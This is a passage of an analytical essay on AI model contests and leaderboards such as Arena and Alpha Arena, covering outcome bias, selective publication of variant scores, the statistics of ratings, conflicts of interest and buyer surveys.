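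Streaks can persuade people even when the process is plainly random. In *Would You Pay for Transparently Useless Advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) had students in Thailand and Singapore bet on flips of a fair coin. Before each flip, a student could pay to see a prediction in a sealed envelope. Students who didn't pay found out afterwards whether it had been right. After a short run of correct predictions, students became more willing to pay for the next one.

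People also judge decisions by how they turn out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, including everything the decision-maker had known and what happened next. The students rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when it had turned out well, and they were more willing to let that person decide for them. Yet when asked, the students said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

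Bitcoin Magazine, for example, called Qwen's purchase of bitcoin with 20-fold leverage the most successful trade so far and described the position as simple. With that much leverage, a fall of about 5% in the price of bitcoin would have wiped out the money behind the trade, and the same decision would have looked reckless.

In November 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange BingX made it easy to act on such judgements by opening a contest in which models trade $10,000 each and users can copy the best performer's trades with one click. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer studied this kind of service in an experimental market in *Copy Trading* (2020). Participants took more risk when they could see how successful others had been, and still more when they could copy them directly. In a short contest, the leader is often a model that made large bets and got lucky, so users who copy it also make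 large bets but may not be as lucky.

### Generalising from one answer

A contest tests one task, but people use the result to guess how a model will do at others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured such guesses. Participants saw a question and whether it had been answered correctly, then judged whether the same answerer would get another question right. They made about 19,000 of these judgements on 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks.

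Software could predict where people expected language models to succeed or fail, but those expectations were often wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

An invented example shows how a stronger model can leave its users worse off. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $19, so a model is worth using only on questions it gets right more than 95% of the time. A weak model fails visibly at most things, so people trust it with only ten easy questions out of a hundred. It gets them all right, and they earn $10. A strong model impresses people by solving a hard problem, so they give it all hundred questions. It gets 90 right, which earns $90, but the ten mistakes cost $190, for a net loss of $100.

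*Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found a likely reason for the mismatch. Participants in its experiments assumed that maths questions that are hard for people would also be hard for an AI. If the AI failed an easy question, they expected it to fail harder ones, and if it solved a hard one, they expected it to solve easier ones. That rule works well for judging a student, but the AI's results in the study were unrelated to how difficult people found the questions.

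Chess and trading are hard for people, so contests can lead them to see a model as generally intelligent after a win at chess or generally incompetent after a silly blunder.

### Many votes, but the same bias

Crowd votes seem to solve the problem of small samples, and the ratings of LMArena, now called Arena, are very influential. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that "billions of dollars of investment are now being evaluated based on those scores".

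More votes reduce the sampling error of a rating, but they don't reduce its *bias*, an error that tends to push the votes in one direction. Between two equal models, one rating point changes the expected win rate by about 0.144 percentage points. After *n* votes, the win rate has a standard error of 50/√*n* percentage points, so the standard error of the rating is about

(50/√*n*) / 0.144 ≈ 347/√*n*.

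Now suppose the voters like long, friendly answers, and a developer gains 20 points by training a model to write them, without making it more useful. The typical total error combines the two errors as √(sampling error² + bias²):

| Votes | Sampling error | Total error with a 20-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 22.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 20.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 20.0 |

A hundred times as many votes make the rating look ten times as precise, but hardly any more accurate.

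*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that some developers gained an unfair advantage on LMArena by choosing which scores to publish. LMArena let developers see the private results and didn't require them to release every variant. The paper counted 27 anonymous Meta models on the site in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

If 27 identical models each received 1,000 votes, the highest scorer would on average land about 22 points above its true rating, purely by luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a small model of their own. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models scored between them.

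LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores agreed within their margins of error. That is correct, since they were about 1.1 standard errors apart. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can keep the higher score and discard the other still gains from the noise.

The two sides disagree about how much developers gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper describes the results inconsistently. It says in one place that ten variants add about 100 points, and in another that 20 variants add only about 50. LMArena objected that the size of the effect depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrived. That is close to the 14 points the formula above gives for 50 identical models.

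LMArena's figure seems reasonable for luck alone. But if the variants really differ, the developer also finds the one that voters like most, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. Whether it benefits users depends on how well the votes reflect what users need.

Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would have changed.

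Llama 4 shows the problem more directly. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which LMArena described Meta's entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". That version had ranked second, while the version people could download later entered the table in 32nd place. More votes would have given a more precise rating of the customised version, which the public couldn't use.

Singh and colleagues also wrote that only some developers knew they could test many variants. LMArena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier wording was unclear.

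Arena has since changed some rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, labels a score preliminary if voters tested the model before its release, until enough new votes arrive. A developer that releases a model early through Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. This should help prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case.

A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time, but the policy requires neither.

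### Who benefits

Arena began as a university project and presents itself as a neutral third party, but it now sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep its largest customers happy. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*, reported in June that the paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. By October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

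Its critics had interests too. Several researchers who worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion* were employed by Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticises. The paper discloses this, along with the models they had entered. Some of its criticisms rest on arithmetic that anyone can check.

Nof1 benefits even when the models lose. ThinkAdvisor describes Nof1's main business as a system that lets private investors build their own trading agents. SUI Group, which put $3 million into Nof1's $15 million funding round, said in its release that the contests had "validated Nof1's core thesis" that today's leading models need purpose-built training and infrastructure to trade well. The losses are consistent with that thesis, but no purpose-built system took part, so the results would look much the same if language models traded badly regardless of training and infrastructure.

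Google runs Game Arena and enters its own Gemini models, and Alibaba's staff built Business Arena. These interests are a good reason to check the results, but they don't make them wrong. Gemini finished third in Google's first chess exhibition, and a Gemini model, not one of Alibaba's, won Business Arena. An organiser could still favour its own models in less obvious ways, for example by choosing a task that suits them, so it helps when outsiders can inspect the harness and the full record of results.

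### What is known about purchases

Headlines and bets show that people pay attention to contests, but not that companies buy different models because of them. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, the investment firm a16z reported that companies used public rankings such as LMArena's as a first filter, but relied more on their own tests and their developers' feedback. Security and cost had also become more important to them. a16z is an investor in LMArena, so it had no obvious reason to understate the influence of rankings.

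Another 2025 survey suggests that winning a contest could have had only a limited effect on sales. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, asked 150 technical decision-makers about the previous year. Only 11% had switched suppliers, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had made no change. A contest between suppliers doesn't help much when a company is upgrading within one supplier's range.

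These surveys are more than a year old, and neither isolates the effect of contests. Asking managers for their reasons may not reveal it either. A manager might shortlist a model after seeing it in the news, test it carefully, and later remember only the test.

Sales figures alone wouldn't show whether contest rankings influence buyers, because a model that wins a contest is often also new, heavily advertised or cheap. Researchers could get a clearer answer by giving buyers the same prices, security information and test results for several models, showing a random half of them a contest ranking as well, and comparing the two groups' choices. A second version of the experiment could add the ranking's margin of error to see whether buyers take it into account.

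One small observation suggests that publicity doesn't always change investors' minds. On the morning after Qwen's win, Malik reported that sentiment among private investors on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, was bearish on Alibaba and bullish on OpenAI, whose model had finished last. The contest may still have had an effect, since many other things influence opinions of a company and there is no comparison with the days before.

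Companies also seem to want more specific evidence than a general ranking. IT之家 reports that they are no longer satisfied with standard test scores and want to know which model suits their own business. Arena's paid service is partly a response to that demand.

### Failures that people can see

Contests can also correct exaggerated beliefs about AI. Many people who would never read a technical report on illegal moves could watch a livestream in which leading models lost track of the pieces. Hikaru Nakamura explained the mistakes as they happened, and the BBC reported them to a general audience.

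Coverage of the trading contests also improved. In May 2026, ThinkAdvisor carried a Bloomberg article that used Alpha Arena and similar contests to explain why AI wasn't ready to replace a fund manager. It reported that most of the systems lost money, traded too much and made very different decisions from identical instructions. It also quoted Jim Moran's view that most of the experiments were too short and noisy for firm conclusions. The article described the evidence much better than the headlines about national winners had, and it reached people considering whether to trust AI with their savings.
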